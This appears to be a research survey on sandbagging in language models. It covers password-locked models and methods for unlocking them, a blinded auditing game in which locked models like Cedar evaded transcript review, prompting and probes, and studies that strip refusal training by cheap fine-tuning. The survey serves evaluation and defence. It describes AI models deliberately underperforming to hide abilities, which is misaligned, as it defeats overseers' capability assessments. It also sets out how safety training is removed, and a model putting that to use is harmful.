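Code critiques never reached their ceiling either, even with the reference explanations as demonstrations. The comparison was at fault, because preference training had made the strong policy for critiques better than imitation alone could. When the team used that policy's critiques as demonstrations, the locked model came very close to the ceiling. A recovered fraction below 1 can therefore mean that the model is still partly locked or that the demonstrations are worse than what the model can produce.

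### Unlocking one subject through another

Someone trying to unlock a model may have good demonstrations for only some of its hidden capabilities. The team divided each set of problems into domains, trained on 512 demonstrations from one domain, and measured the average score across all domains. They also built a second set of models with a different password for each domain. During locking, they trained these models to answer weakly when given the password for the wrong domain, which taught the models to treat the domains separately.

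The table gives approximate percentage scores read from the study's plots. The unlocked columns show scores after training on one domain.

| Domains | Locked, one password | Unlocked, one password | Locked, separate passwords | Unlocked, separate passwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH: algebra, geometry, numbers | 3 | 45 | 3 | 45 |
| MATH: four levels of difficulty | 4 | 50 | 31 | 49 |
| MMLU: biology, law, STEM, other | 35 | 50–60 | 39 | 57 |
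| Programming and MATH | 5 | 29 | 5 | 25–30 |

For MATH, training on one domain worked as well as training on all of them. For algebra, geometry and numbers, both approaches scored within about three points of the model given the password, so the recovered fraction was above 0.9. More surprisingly, training on programming demonstrations also unlocked mathematics, and training on mathematics demonstrations unlocked programming. Recovery on MMLU was less even and depended on which subject the training data came from.

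Using separate passwords made little difference to how far the unlocking spread, even with as few as four demonstrations for MATH and programming or 16 for MMLU. But it weakened some of the locks. A model can't easily tell a level-three problem from a level-four problem, so it often answered well without any password, and the locked score for difficulty levels rose from 4 to 31 per cent. The difficulty-level row is therefore weak evidence that unlocking spreads. The strongest evidence comes from the algebra, geometry and numbers split and from the pairing of programming with MATH, where the locks worked and training on one domain still unlocked the others.

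Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that being right in general is more salient to the model than being right about a particular subject, such as biology, even when the prompt names the subject. Le and colleagues' finding that a direction fitted on school science also unlocks performance on questions about hazardous biology fits this reading. An evaluator may therefore be able to bring out a hidden dangerous ability without dangerous demonstrations, and so may someone who wants to misuse it. In a forum post about the study, Roger and Greenblatt warn that this spread across subjects may be too optimistic a guide to a model that underperforms for its own reasons, since nothing in the study's locked models counteracted the spread.

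The team also tested whether leaving a category out of the locking data would make the lock weaker there, so that fewer demonstrations could unlock the model. They fine-tuned the locked model on demonstrations from the missing category and tested it on that same category. They ran this for three categories and four difficulty levels of MATH and for four subject groups of MMLU. The team describes the approach as not very effective, because the lock had spread to the missing category and training there took about as many demonstrations as with an ordinary lock.

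### Whether any training at all would break the lock

All these results rest on the assumption that the good answers are what unlock the models. But any extra training might disrupt the lock, in which case the quality of the demonstrations would hardly matter. To check, the team fine-tuned the locked models on answers from the weak policy itself, which were no better than the ones the models already gave.

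The score rose slightly in two of the four tasks, but the effect was small compared with that of good demonstrations. It was strongest after four times as many training passes as the team used for good demonstrations, so it can explain only a small part of the main results. The effect also depended on how the team had built the lock. They trained their first MMLU model to match another model's probabilities for the four answer letters rather than the correct letter alone. That model was much more sensitive to weak samples than the one that replaced it, which they used in the main experiments.

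The team calls the effect spurious and gives no cause. Some locks may already be close to opening, so that even training that pushes mostly in unhelpful directions could occasionally unlock a model. An evaluator should run the same control before treating a small gain after fine-tuning as a sign of sandbagging.

### Locks that were there from the start

In the four main tasks, the team added the lock by fine-tuning a model that already had the skill. Locks added this late may be unusually easy to reverse, so the toy task compares them with locks that were part of training from the first step.

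Each problem gives four digits and a short chain of functions from a set of 32. In one example, the digits are 1 6 1 8 and the chain is fn3 then fn5. The first function turns the digits into 0 9 0 7, and the second turns those into 0 0 7 9. The model has to write both results. Without the password, 16 of the functions leave the digits unchanged, so if fn3 is one of them, the first result is still 1 6 1 8. The locked models scored roughly 20 per cent.

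Models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked later. The later locks used either 12,500 or 200,000 examples, and models with more locking data were harder to unlock. Some of the difference between early and late locks may therefore come from the amount of locking data rather than its timing.

A factor of two to four would be a modest gain for a developer who wants suppression to last, and it is far smaller than the difference between a handful of demonstrations and the thousands or more that teaching a new skill can require. Training eventually unlocked every model in the test. The comparison covers only very small models because the team lacked the computing power to train a large language model with a lock from the start.

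### Grading answers instead of writing them

Demonstrations require someone who can do the task, but an evaluator may want to measure an ability that no available person or model has. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. For example, a script can run a program on test cases or compare a final number with the known solution. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore also trained their locked models using only a grade of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones.

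Their simplest method was expert iteration. In each round, the model wrote one answer to each of 640 problems, without the password. The grader scored the answers, and the team kept the 64 best, breaking ties at random. They then fine-tuned the model on those 64 answers as if they were demonstrations and started the next round with the updated model. Fifty rounds produced 32,000 graded answers. If the model sometimes answers well, training on its good answers makes them more common in the next round, and the improvement compounds.

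The second method used pairs. The model wrote two answers to each of 1,100 problems, and the team kept the pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then raised the probability of the right answer y⁺ relative to the wrong answer y⁻ by minimising

−ln σ(β [ln(π(y⁺) ÷ π_ref(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻) ÷ π_ref(y⁻))]).

Here π is the model being trained, π_ref is a fixed reference copy, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β was 0.1. Iterated DPO ran for 12 rounds, each starting with fresh pairs and using the latest model as the new reference.

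Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and critique tasks, provided the locked model's ordinary answers were good enough to start from. Each run took about three hours on one chip. The team could not get PPO, a widely used but more complex reinforcement learning method, to work well.

Finer grades made training somewhat faster but did not change the overall result. For programming, GPT-3.5 rated each solution from 1 to 5. These ratings helped at first, but performance later fell because GPT-3.5 sometimes gave its highest ratings to programs that did not work.

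Expert iteration needs only sampling, grading and ordinary supervised training. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that someone with just fine-tuning access could therefore start using methods like this, though more complex behaviour might require an AI company's expertise in reinforcement learning.

### The exploration limit

Rewards can only reinforce answers that the model produces. Let p be the chance that a sampled answer is correct, and assume for simplicity that it is the same for every problem. One round of expert iteration yields 640p correct answers on average. A pair is useful for DPO only if exactly one of its answers is correct, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p).

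| Starting success rate p | Correct answers among 640 | Chance of a round with none | Correct share of the 64 kept | Useful pairs among 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 128 | practically 0 | 100% | 352 |
| 5% | 32 | practically 0 | 50% | 105 |
| 1% | 6.4 | 0.2% | 10% | 22 |
| 0.1% | 0.64 | 53% | 1% | 2 |

At a success rate of 5 per cent, half of the first training set is correct. If the model learned to reproduce that mixture exactly, half of its next answers would be correct, which could fill all 64 places in the next training set. At 0.1 per cent, more than half of all rounds produce no correct answer, and the model then trains on 64 randomly chosen wrong answers. When a round does produce a correct answer, the other 63 answers in the training set are usually wrong. Fifty rounds at this rate would yield about 32 correct answers, as many as a single round at 5 per cent, but they would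 be too thinly spread to have the same effect.

The team varied the weak policy that the locked models imitated, using Pythia models with 7 billion, 1 billion and 400 million parameters. Weaker starting behaviour made unlocking slower and sometimes prevented it. At the extreme, the team locked a model to write tokens drawn from a fixed random distribution. Rewards could not unlock this model because it had practically no chance of writing a working program, so there was never a good answer to reinforce. Demonstrations did unlock it, and it needed only slightly more of them than the other locked models did, so the ability was still easy to recover.

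In one exception, a model locked to the random policy did better than chance after its first round of DPO. The team found this very surprising and suspects it is related to the effect they saw when training on weak samples.

MATH was the main failure among the realistic locks. When the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is very bad at mathematics, reward training recovered much less than it did for programming. Greenblatt and colleagues attribute this to a failure to find good solutions. A shortage of correct answers can't fully explain it, though, because a locked score of 3 per cent implies about 19 correct answers in each round. A likely reason is that the grader checks only the final answer. A model imitating Pythia-1B may reach the right number through bad reasoning, and training on that solution also reinforces the bad reasoning. There could therefore be far fewer good solutions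 than correct answers.

In one variation on the password, the lock depended on whether a problem was in English or in Spanish with different notation. Supervised training on a few examples raised performance in the weak setting to roughly 40 per cent or more, while expert iteration left it below 30 per cent after about 30,000 graded samples.

In slides from November 2024, Krasheninnikov says these results justify a "moderate update" against successful sandbagging where good demonstrations exist, and a smaller one where an evaluator can only judge answers. Roger and Greenblatt add that a model might avoid giving good answers during reward training, which would leave no good answers to reinforce.

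### Finding the first good answers

Later work on reinforcement learning found the same limit in ordinary models when a problem is too hard for them. Many of these studies use GRPO, a method that samples a group of answers to one problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer fails, every reward equals the average, and the problem contributes nothing to the gradient. In a group of 16, the chance of at least one success is 56 per cent if each answer has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, but only 1.6 per cent if each has a 0.1 per cent chance.

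Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, used a simple puzzle to isolate the problem of a model that earns no rewards. The model sees a list of connections that form a star and must give the path from the centre to the end of one arm. With three short arms, a model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded about 20 per cent of the time before training, and all four reinforcement learning methods solved the task. With ten arms of ten nodes each, the model never succeeded before training, and all four methods failed. Three of the methods were meant to help when rewards are scarce, by crediting useful steps or encouraging varied answers, but they still needed some attempts to succeed.

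Changing the training data succeeded after changes to the algorithm had failed. When half of the training puzzles had five arms of five nodes, the model eventually solved the large ones too. The choice of easier puzzle mattered. After training with two-armed stars, the model often explored only two arms of a ten-armed star before answering. When the easier puzzles had arms only two nodes long, the model learned to look up a single connection and showed no sign of backtracking.

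*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result for easy problems. A model with 4 billion parameters solved fewer than half of a large set of mathematics problems even once in 32 attempts. Adding easier problems sped up early progress on the hard ones, but progress then stopped at a lower level than with hard problems alone, while the model kept improving on what it could already do. The two findings are compatible if an easy problem helps mainly when it requires the same procedure as the hard one, as a smaller star does but an unrelated algebra question may not.

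A locked model might benefit more from easy problems than either of these models did, because it doesn't have to learn the hard skill. Greenblatt and colleagues found that demonstrations at one level of difficulty unlocked the others. Rewarding a locked model on easy problems that it occasionally solves might therefore also unlock its ability to solve harder ones. This is only an inference, since Prakash and Buvanesh, like Qu and colleagues, worked with models that weren't locked.

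Another approach is to train on imperfect demonstrations first and then on rewards. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned a locked model on just 16 samples from a model of intermediate ability, either Pythia-7B or Stable Zephyr 2B, and then applied expert iteration or iterated DPO. The short first stage was very helpful, and the combination often reached high performance in fewer steps than rewards alone. The first stage makes the model more likely to produce good answers, and training on rewards can then improve it beyond the quality of the samples, which supervised training on the same samples could not do.

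The first stage can go on too long. The team compared 8 passes through the samples with 64 and concluded that this stage should stop earlier than the validation score indicates. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) describes a possible reason. Supervised training before reinforcement learning improved a model's first attempts but quickly made its answers less varied. After about 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, its chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts had dropped. A model that has closely copied 16 mediocre answers may score better at first but be less likely to produce an excellent one by chance.

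Qu and colleagues avoid this by putting the opening of a correct, human-written solution in the prompt as a hint, without training the model to imitate it. The model finishes the problem and is rewarded if the answer is right. It also trains on the same problems without the hint, and what it learns with the hint carries over to them. On a set of hard problems, this method solved 10 per cent more than standard training. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) takes the idea further by adjusting the length of the hint during training to keep the success rate near a target. According to earlier work, the best success rate for learning is about 50 per cent. The hints then shrink to nothing, so the final model works without them.

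Deng (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, pairing each mathematics problem with a smaller model's wrong attempt at a different problem. The trained model scored 71.98 per cent on a standard test, averaged over ten runs, compared with 70.82 per cent for reinforcement learning alone and 54.20 per cent before training. When the drafts were correct and for the same problem, the score peaked at about 57 per cent and then fell to about 36, because the model learned to copy the draft.

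Most of the improvement in Deng's experiment therefore came from ordinary reinforcement learning. The drafts made a larger difference on recent competition problems when the model had 1,024 attempts at each. On the 2025 set, the model solved 72.6 per cent when trained with drafts and 66.9 per cent when trained without them. Training with drafts was also about ten points ahead on the 2026 set, but nearly five points behind on the 2024 set. Each set contains only 30 problems, and Deng ran this comparison with two random seeds.

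Weak examples have also helped models that act in several steps. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, fine-tuned a strong model on a weaker model's successful and failed action sequences, arranged these sequences in a tree, and searched the tree to improve the strong model further. They report substantial gains in reasoning and decision-making. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026) found that advice from a language model sped up learning in simple grid worlds even when much of the advice was poor.

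An evaluator who has a correct solution from which to take hints may not need them to unlock a model, because on tasks with long answers, one complete demonstration is often enough without any rewards. Hints would be more useful for a task that people can begin but not finish. Weak samples require only a grader that can recognise success, so they suit the harder case in which the model's hidden ability exceeds anything the evaluator can demonstrate.

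## A blinded audit with and without fine-tuning

The researchers in those experiments had locked the models themselves, so they knew there was an ability to recover. An outside evaluator who sees a low score doesn't know whether there is one. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models), the research organisation FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study that put evaluators in that position. A red team prepared five models and secretly locked some of them. A blue team then tried to identify the locked ones, first without training the models and later with training.

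### The rules of the game

The rules describe teams of three or four people, although the paper lists four contributors on the red team and five on the final blue team. The blue team received each model's weights, along with its transcripts and scores on five tests: reasoning puzzles, code completion, graduate-level science questions, tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, and hacking puzzles in which the model uses software tools to find a hidden string. For each model, the team estimated the probability that it was sandbagging, overall and on most of the tests. The team was allowed to compare a model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model it knew was not locked, but not to compare the five models with one another or try to work out which public models they came from.

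The first phase lasted 160 person-hours. The blue team could read transcripts, change prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models or use gradients. The second phase added 80 person-hours and permitted training. If all five members shared the work equally, each spent about four working days on the first phase and two on the second.

To win, the blue team had to give every locked model an overall probability of at least 90 per cent and every benign model 50 per cent or less. A referee also had to rate the legibility of the evidence for each accusation at least 4 out of 7.

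Each of the red team's locked models had to score at least ten points higher with its password than without it on at least one test. Each benign model could score no more than five points below the public model it came from, because a larger drop might itself have been a hidden lock. The red team could also give any model odd habits, so the blue team could not win simply by noticing that a model had been fine-tuned.

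| Model | What the red team did | Blue team's estimate without training | Blue team's estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Locked it on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Locked it on hacking puzzles only; added double negatives and repeated answer options | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No lock; added the same habits as Oak's | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No lock; made it switch languages occasionally | 91% | 49% |
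| Yew | No lock; padded a small model to look large | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Calling all five benign would have been correct for three. The researchers suspect that the team exaggerated its estimates to meet the winning thresholds, so the exact percentages matter less than the classifications they imply.

### Why transcripts and prompts misled the auditors

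The blue team had done better in an easier trial game. One locked model had learned from answers written under instructions to underperform, and its mistakes looked deliberate, such as rounding to one decimal place when the task asked for two. The blue team put the chance that it was locked at 91 per cent. A second locked model had learned from the real mistakes of weaker models, and the team put its chance at only 49 per cent. For the final game, the red team therefore trained both Cedar and Oak to imitate a weaker model.

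Cedar's errors then looked like genuine mistakes. Asked for the number of musical instruments in a list that included five trombones, Cedar counted items instead of instruments and answered 8. With its password, it gave the right answer, 11. The small reference model answered 6. The blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts and reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

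The same scrutiny produced false alarms. Yew was the reference model with 300 extra layers that passed their input through unchanged, which brought it to 73 billion parameters. The blue team expected more from a model of that size and became suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed. An automated transcript reader flagged Baobab partly because its score on the science questions, 49.9 per cent, was close to half.

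The blue team based most of its first-phase verdicts on prompting. It tried worked examples and 16 system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation), including psalms and orders to fail. It reasoned that a locked model might improve a lot with text that shouldn't help a benign one. But benign models also improved with irrelevant text, and different models responded to different prompts, so the reference model was a poor guide to what was normal. Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew or the reference model did. After the game, the researchers found that average gains didn't differ significantly between tests where a model was locked and tests where it wasn't. Prompts helped to identify a locked model only when the researchers could compare it with the same model before it was locked, which an auditor normally can't do.

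The team's verdict on Oak was its only correct one in the first phase, and it was partly luck. A prompt had raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by eight points, and the team put the probability of sandbagging on them at 75 per cent. But it put the probability at 92 per cent for the reasoning puzzles, where Oak had no lock.

The best evidence without training came from deception probes, which are simple classifiers that detect possible signs of dishonesty in a model's activations. The probes gave high scores for Cedar on many tests, but double negatives also triggered them in Baobab, and they did not work on Oak. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. Access to a model's internals was therefore not enough, even though one of the signals was right.

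### One solved transcript

In the second phase, the blue team relied mainly on fine-tuning with a single demonstration. For each model and test, it looked for a question that Claude Opus 4, a stronger model, consistently solved and the model under test consistently failed. It then trained the model on Claude's transcript for up to 64 passes, measured the test score at several points during training, and kept the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with the largest gain. The team set the learning rates by hand so that each model mastered its training question around the middle of the run. The rules allowed up to 16 demonstrations, but the team expected a single demonstration to improve benign models less than several would.

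The table gives scores as percentages. The last column is for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the public model from which the red team made both Cedar and Oak.

| Model and test | Locked | With password | After one demonstration | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, reasoning puzzles | 75 | 90 | 92 | 89 |
| Cedar, code completion | 44 | 48 | 53 | 48 |
| Cedar, science questions | 37 | 45 | 54 | 49 |
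| Cedar, hacking puzzles | 31 | 58 | 59 | 56 |
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Oak, hacking puzzles | 28 | 41 | 64 | 56 |

On every test, Cedar did better after one demonstration than with its password, and its scores tended to rise most on the tests where the lock had lowered them most. The blue team concluded from this that Cedar was locked. The findings also extend the earlier single-demonstration results to a 70-billion-parameter model and to tasks that require many steps and tools.

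The blue team had no time during the game to set up fine-tuning on tests that involve tools, so it never ran the training that would have exposed Oak. The researchers got the result in the last row after the game, when they knew which models had locks.

Oak's recovered fraction, with the password score as the ceiling, is

(64 − 28) ÷ (41 − 28) = 36 ÷ 13 ≈ 2.8.

The researchers also give the gain as 35 points, which makes the fraction about 2.7. Both fractions are far above 1, so the training did more than remove the lock.

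The password returned Oak to 41 per cent, 15 points below the model it came from. The fine-tuning that installed the lock may have damaged Oak's use of tools, or the password may have opened the lock only partly. Taylor, a member of the red team, and Bloom, the referee, write in a forum post on the game that it was difficult to create these models without degrading their performance on tool-use tasks. Training on one demonstration also raised the never-locked Llama model from 57 to 63 per cent, almost Oak's final score. With 63 per cent as the ceiling, Oak's recovered fraction is 36 ÷ 35, or about 1.03. Of Oak's 36-point gain, 13 points match the effect of the password, 15 bring it level with the original model, and the last eight are similar to what a model without a lock gains from the same training.

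Oak's failure was probably easy to repair because it mostly wrote commands in a format that the test software rejected, and training on a transcript full of valid commands corrects that directly. The red team noted that more tolerant software might have removed the gap without any training. The password gap is also a small base for measuring recovery, since 13 points on a test of 78 puzzles is about ten puzzles.

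### Training on other tasks, and against refusals

An evaluator may have no demonstration of the task that matters most, so the blue team tried training a model on one test and measuring it on another. This worked well with Cedar. Training on a single science transcript raised its score on the hacking puzzles by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score to 100 per cent. Tic-tac-toe transcripts were the only ones that did not help on other tests.

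Fine-tuning failed with Oak and misled the blue team. Training on a transcript of a reasoning puzzle raised Oak's score on those puzzles by seven points but did not raise its score on the hacking puzzles. Because the team saw no consistent improvement across tasks, it lowered its estimate for Oak from 93 to 49 per cent, which made its only correct verdict wrong.

This seems to conflict with Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that demonstrations in one domain unlocked others, even when each domain had its own password. The results probably differ because their models were locked in the domain that supplied the demonstrations, whereas Oak already did its best on reasoning puzzles. Opening Oak's lock would not have made the demonstrated answers any more likely, so training on those answers would not have pushed the model toward opening it. If this is right, evaluators can rely on unlocking to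 spread only from a task on which the model is underperforming, and they don't know which tasks those are.

The blue team also trained the models on about 4,000 examples of compliance with harmful requests, a method that had unlocked some sandbagging models in earlier studies. In the game, refusals fell almost to zero, but neither Cedar nor Oak recovered, and scores on most tests dropped. Attempts with other settings after the game did no better. The researchers point out that the earlier studies often used training data much closer to the tests. Cedar and Oak had also learned to give weak answers rather than refuse.

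### Removing a lock and proving that there was one

One demonstration on the right task restored the full performance of both locked models. It was less reliable as a test for locks because it sometimes improved benign models too. Baobab gained ten points on the science questions, from 55 to 65 per cent, and the small reference model gained ten on the reasoning puzzles. The reference model gained as much on those puzzles from a programming transcript, so improvement across tasks did not prove that a model was locked either.

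Fine-tuning gave a more misleading result on tic-tac-toe. It raised Baobab's score from 28 to 98 per cent and Maple's from 5 to 59, although neither model had a lock. The opponent always made the same replies, so a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration. The large gains therefore did not show a hidden ability or much new skill at the game.

The procedure also favours positive results. The team kept the best of several checkpoints, including the model before fine-tuning, so the measured gain could never be negative and chance fluctuations could only raise it.

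Excluding tic-tac-toe, no benign model gained more than about ten points from fine-tuning, while the locked models gained at least 17 wherever the password raised their scores by ten or more. A threshold of 15 points would therefore have separated them. But this threshold was chosen with knowledge of which models were locked, and it rests on only two locked models with the same parent. On code completion, the password raised Cedar's score by only four points, and Cedar's nine-point gain after training was within the benign range. So a developer or a model that held back a little on many tasks could go unnoticed.

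Removing a lock is easier than detecting one because the evaluator doesn't need to know why a model underperforms. To measure what models can do, the evaluator must bring every model up to its best performance, whether the shortfall came from a lock, clumsy prompting or damage during training. Detection requires telling these causes apart, even though training can correct all of them. Noise injection had a similar weakness after the game, since it responded to underperformance in general.

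Detection still matters because sandbagging could point to other deceptive behaviour, as the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes. Restoring a score on hacking puzzles doesn't address such behaviour or show who or what caused the underperformance. The researchers recommend that, in the short term, developers train on the evaluation task itself to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they can prove it is there.

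It is uncertain how well this recommendation would protect against a real sandbagging model. Taylor and Bloom think their models may have been unrealistically hard to detect, because the red team trained them directly to underperform. A model that had to work out when to fail might reveal this in its written reasoning. They also think the models may have been unrealistically easy to unlock, since a model with its own reasons to underperform might resist. It could, for example, do well on tasks that looked like training and continue to fail elsewhere. The red team also worked on another model, Willow, that was more likely to represent itself as deliberately underperforming, but it wasn't ready in time. With ten models across two games and a single blue team, the results can't be used to estimate a detection rate.

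There are also practical limits. Open-ended work such as research may lack both good demonstrations and reliable grades. Models that reason at length often develop their own style of reasoning, and training on another model's transcripts could disrupt it.

### What a low score tells an outside evaluator

A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do. Without fine-tuning, an evaluator would have put Oak at 28 per cent on the hacking puzzles, or about 36 per cent with the prompt that helped. Fine-tuning on one demonstration raised its score to 64 per cent. If a developer's policy required stronger safeguards for any model that solved half of these puzzles, Oak would have met that threshold only when tested with fine-tuning.

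Fine-tuning access raises this lower bound but doesn't make it an upper bound, because the demonstration may be poor or the evaluator may train on the wrong task, as the blue team did with Oak. Still, a score that remains low after good training on the task itself is much better evidence of inability than one that remains low after 16 prompts.

Outside evaluators often can't run this check because access to training "is not always available to external testing organisations", according to the AI Security Institute. Apollo Research (2026), a company that evaluates AI models, reports that several frontier developers have voluntarily given outsiders access before release. Access of other kinds can be substantial. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the evaluation group METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning they write before answering)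 for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Reading this reasoning could expose a model that plans its failures in writing, but it would be less useful against one like Cedar, which fails without any such plan.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for evaluating dangerous capabilities. At the lowest level, evaluators can query the model, including versions without refusal training and with safety filters switched off, but cannot fine-tune it. They regard this as the minimum under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A version without refusal training would help if the model had been declining to answer. But anti-refusal training failed on Cedar and Oak, which suggests that such a version would not reveal an ability hidden behind plausible mistakes.

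The middle level adds unfiltered fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, which the single-demonstration method requires. Charnock and colleagues associate this level with the code's "state of the art" standard and suggest it for models whose capabilities have jumped significantly. They note that OpenAI has offered supervised fine-tuning on custom data before, and they think the middle level is clearly feasible for frontier companies. Their highest level adds full access to activations and gradients, but activations alone can't yet replace training, since the edit that Le and colleagues tested works poorly without the password.

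Time also matters. Under the code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In the game, the blue team had permission to train Oak on the right task but missed it because it ran out of time.

### The security costs of wider access

Developers have reasons to be cautious. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who fine-tunes a model learns which data bring out harmful abilities and which methods get round its safeguards. A leak of either would help attackers, and a dishonest evaluator could misuse the model directly. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and access to activations and gradients may let an outsider reconstruct some of its parameters. Evaluators who work for several companies may also carry know-how between them.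 Even when the evaluator is trustworthy, staff have to spend time setting up and supervising the access.

Some of these risks depend on how the developer provides the access. The blue team's successful method would work through a fine-tuning interface that let the evaluator control the training settings and test the saved checkpoints while the weights stayed on the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues also recommend accounts that expire automatically, logs of all evaluator activity, non-disclosure agreements and, for the most sensitive work, evaluation on the developer's premises. Based on practice in other industries, they think such measures can probably contain the risks, but they have not tested this. Some more advanced privacy tools are still too slow or awkward for routine use on large models.

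A Google-supported report by the British defence think tank RUSI (2026) takes a similar approach. It maps types of access to security risks in a matrix and proposes accompanying controls. A blanket rule for or against outside access would not account for how the risks differ by type of access. For example, fine-tuning on a developer's servers still exposes dangerous abilities, but it carries less risk of theft than handing over a copy of the weights.

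Regulators may get more access than private evaluators do. The EU's AI Act refers to access through an interface and to "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed draft rules that would spell this out for the European Commission's own evaluations. The draft lists model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that a provider gives its own employees.

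## Removing refusals by fine-tuning

Refusals are the simplest kind of suppression to undo with fine-tuning. Developers usually add them late, after a model has learned chemistry, programming and other subjects in its main training run. The model keeps that knowledge, so fine-tuning only has to stop the refusals. Training against refusals did not unlock Cedar and Oak, which gave weak answers instead of refusing.

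For a given set of requests, willingness and ability combine roughly as follows:

useful answers = share of requests the model complies with × share of those answers that are any good.

Suppose a model complies with 2 per cent of harmful requests and could answer 90 per cent of them well. Users then get a useful answer 1.8 per cent of the time. If fine-tuning raises compliance to 98 per cent and changes nothing else, that rises to 88 per cent. A model that could answer only 5 per cent of the requests well would give useful answers less than 5 per cent of the time after the same training. Most studies of refusal removal measure compliance and report less about the quality of the answers.

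### The 2023 studies

Three studies from late 2023 showed that fine-tuning on a few hundred examples or fewer can remove a model's refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10 to 100 examples of harmful requests with harmful answers. They then tested the models on 330 other requests from 11 categories of prohibited use. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, trained eight open models from five organisations on 100 examples. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, trained GPT-4 on 340 examples, with access only through OpenAI's interface.

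| Model | Training examples | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 10 | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 100 | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| GPT-4 | 340 | 6.8% | 94.9% |

The studies used different requests and different standards for what counts as harmful, so the table can't be used to rank the models, but the changes within each row are very large. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples took only five updates to its weights, whereas Meta had used about 100,000 examples to make its Llama 2 chat models safe. In Yang and colleagues' other seven models, fine-tuning raised violation rates from between 0 and 25.5 per cent to between 98 and 99.5 per cent.

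Removing refusals was no harder in larger models. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish trained an adapter for the largest Llama 2 chat model on one graphics chip for less than $200. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the adapted model refused five. The cost then fell further. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in 30 minutes on one chip, and from the 8-billion version in one minute.

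This training probably released existing abilities rather than teaching new ones, because its effect spread well beyond the examples. Yang and colleagues tested their models on three categories of request that the training data left out. They also trained only in English, yet violations by Llama-2-13B-Chat rose from about 19 per cent to 98.5 per cent in Chinese and 92.5 per cent in French. Lermen and colleagues' model stopped refusing most requests about copyright, a subject missing from its training. A hundred English examples can't contain the answers to unrelated questions in French, so the answers must have come from what the model already knew.

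General ability also survived the fine-tuning. On MMLU, Lermen and colleagues' model rose from 62 to 63 per cent, and Zhan and colleagues' GPT-4 fell from 82.0 to 81.3. GPT-4 kept its scores even though a weaker model had written its training answers. Weak demonstrations held back the password-locked models, probably because those models had to learn from the demonstrations how well to perform, whereas a refusing model mainly has to learn that it should answer.

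Zhan and colleagues also wrote 16 requests that were more complex and potentially more dangerous. The tuned GPT-4 still refused six of them when asked directly, and answered those six only after some further conversation.

### When the training data are harmless

Qi, Zeng and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on ordinary instruction-following datasets, of the kind a business might use to make a model more helpful. After one pass through Alpaca, a popular dataset, the rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama-2-7B-Chat. A second dataset had slightly smaller effects. The researchers suggest that the model may forget some of its safety training as it learns other things, or that training it to be helpful may work directly against its tendency to refuse.

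Harmless data weakens refusals much less consistently than harmful data does. In later experiments, training on dialogue summaries raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5 to 23.4 per cent in Llama-2-7B-Chat, but only from 1.8 to 2.0 per cent in Google's similarly sized Gemma. School mathematics problems had little effect on either model. Li and colleagues ran their own tests for their 2026 survey and also found that entirely harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training, though results vary by model. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service therefore can't assume that the model's refusals will survive or that they will disappear.

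### Why refusals give way so quickly

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. If h is a harmful answer to a request x, and h₁ is its first token, then

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(rest of h | x, h₁).

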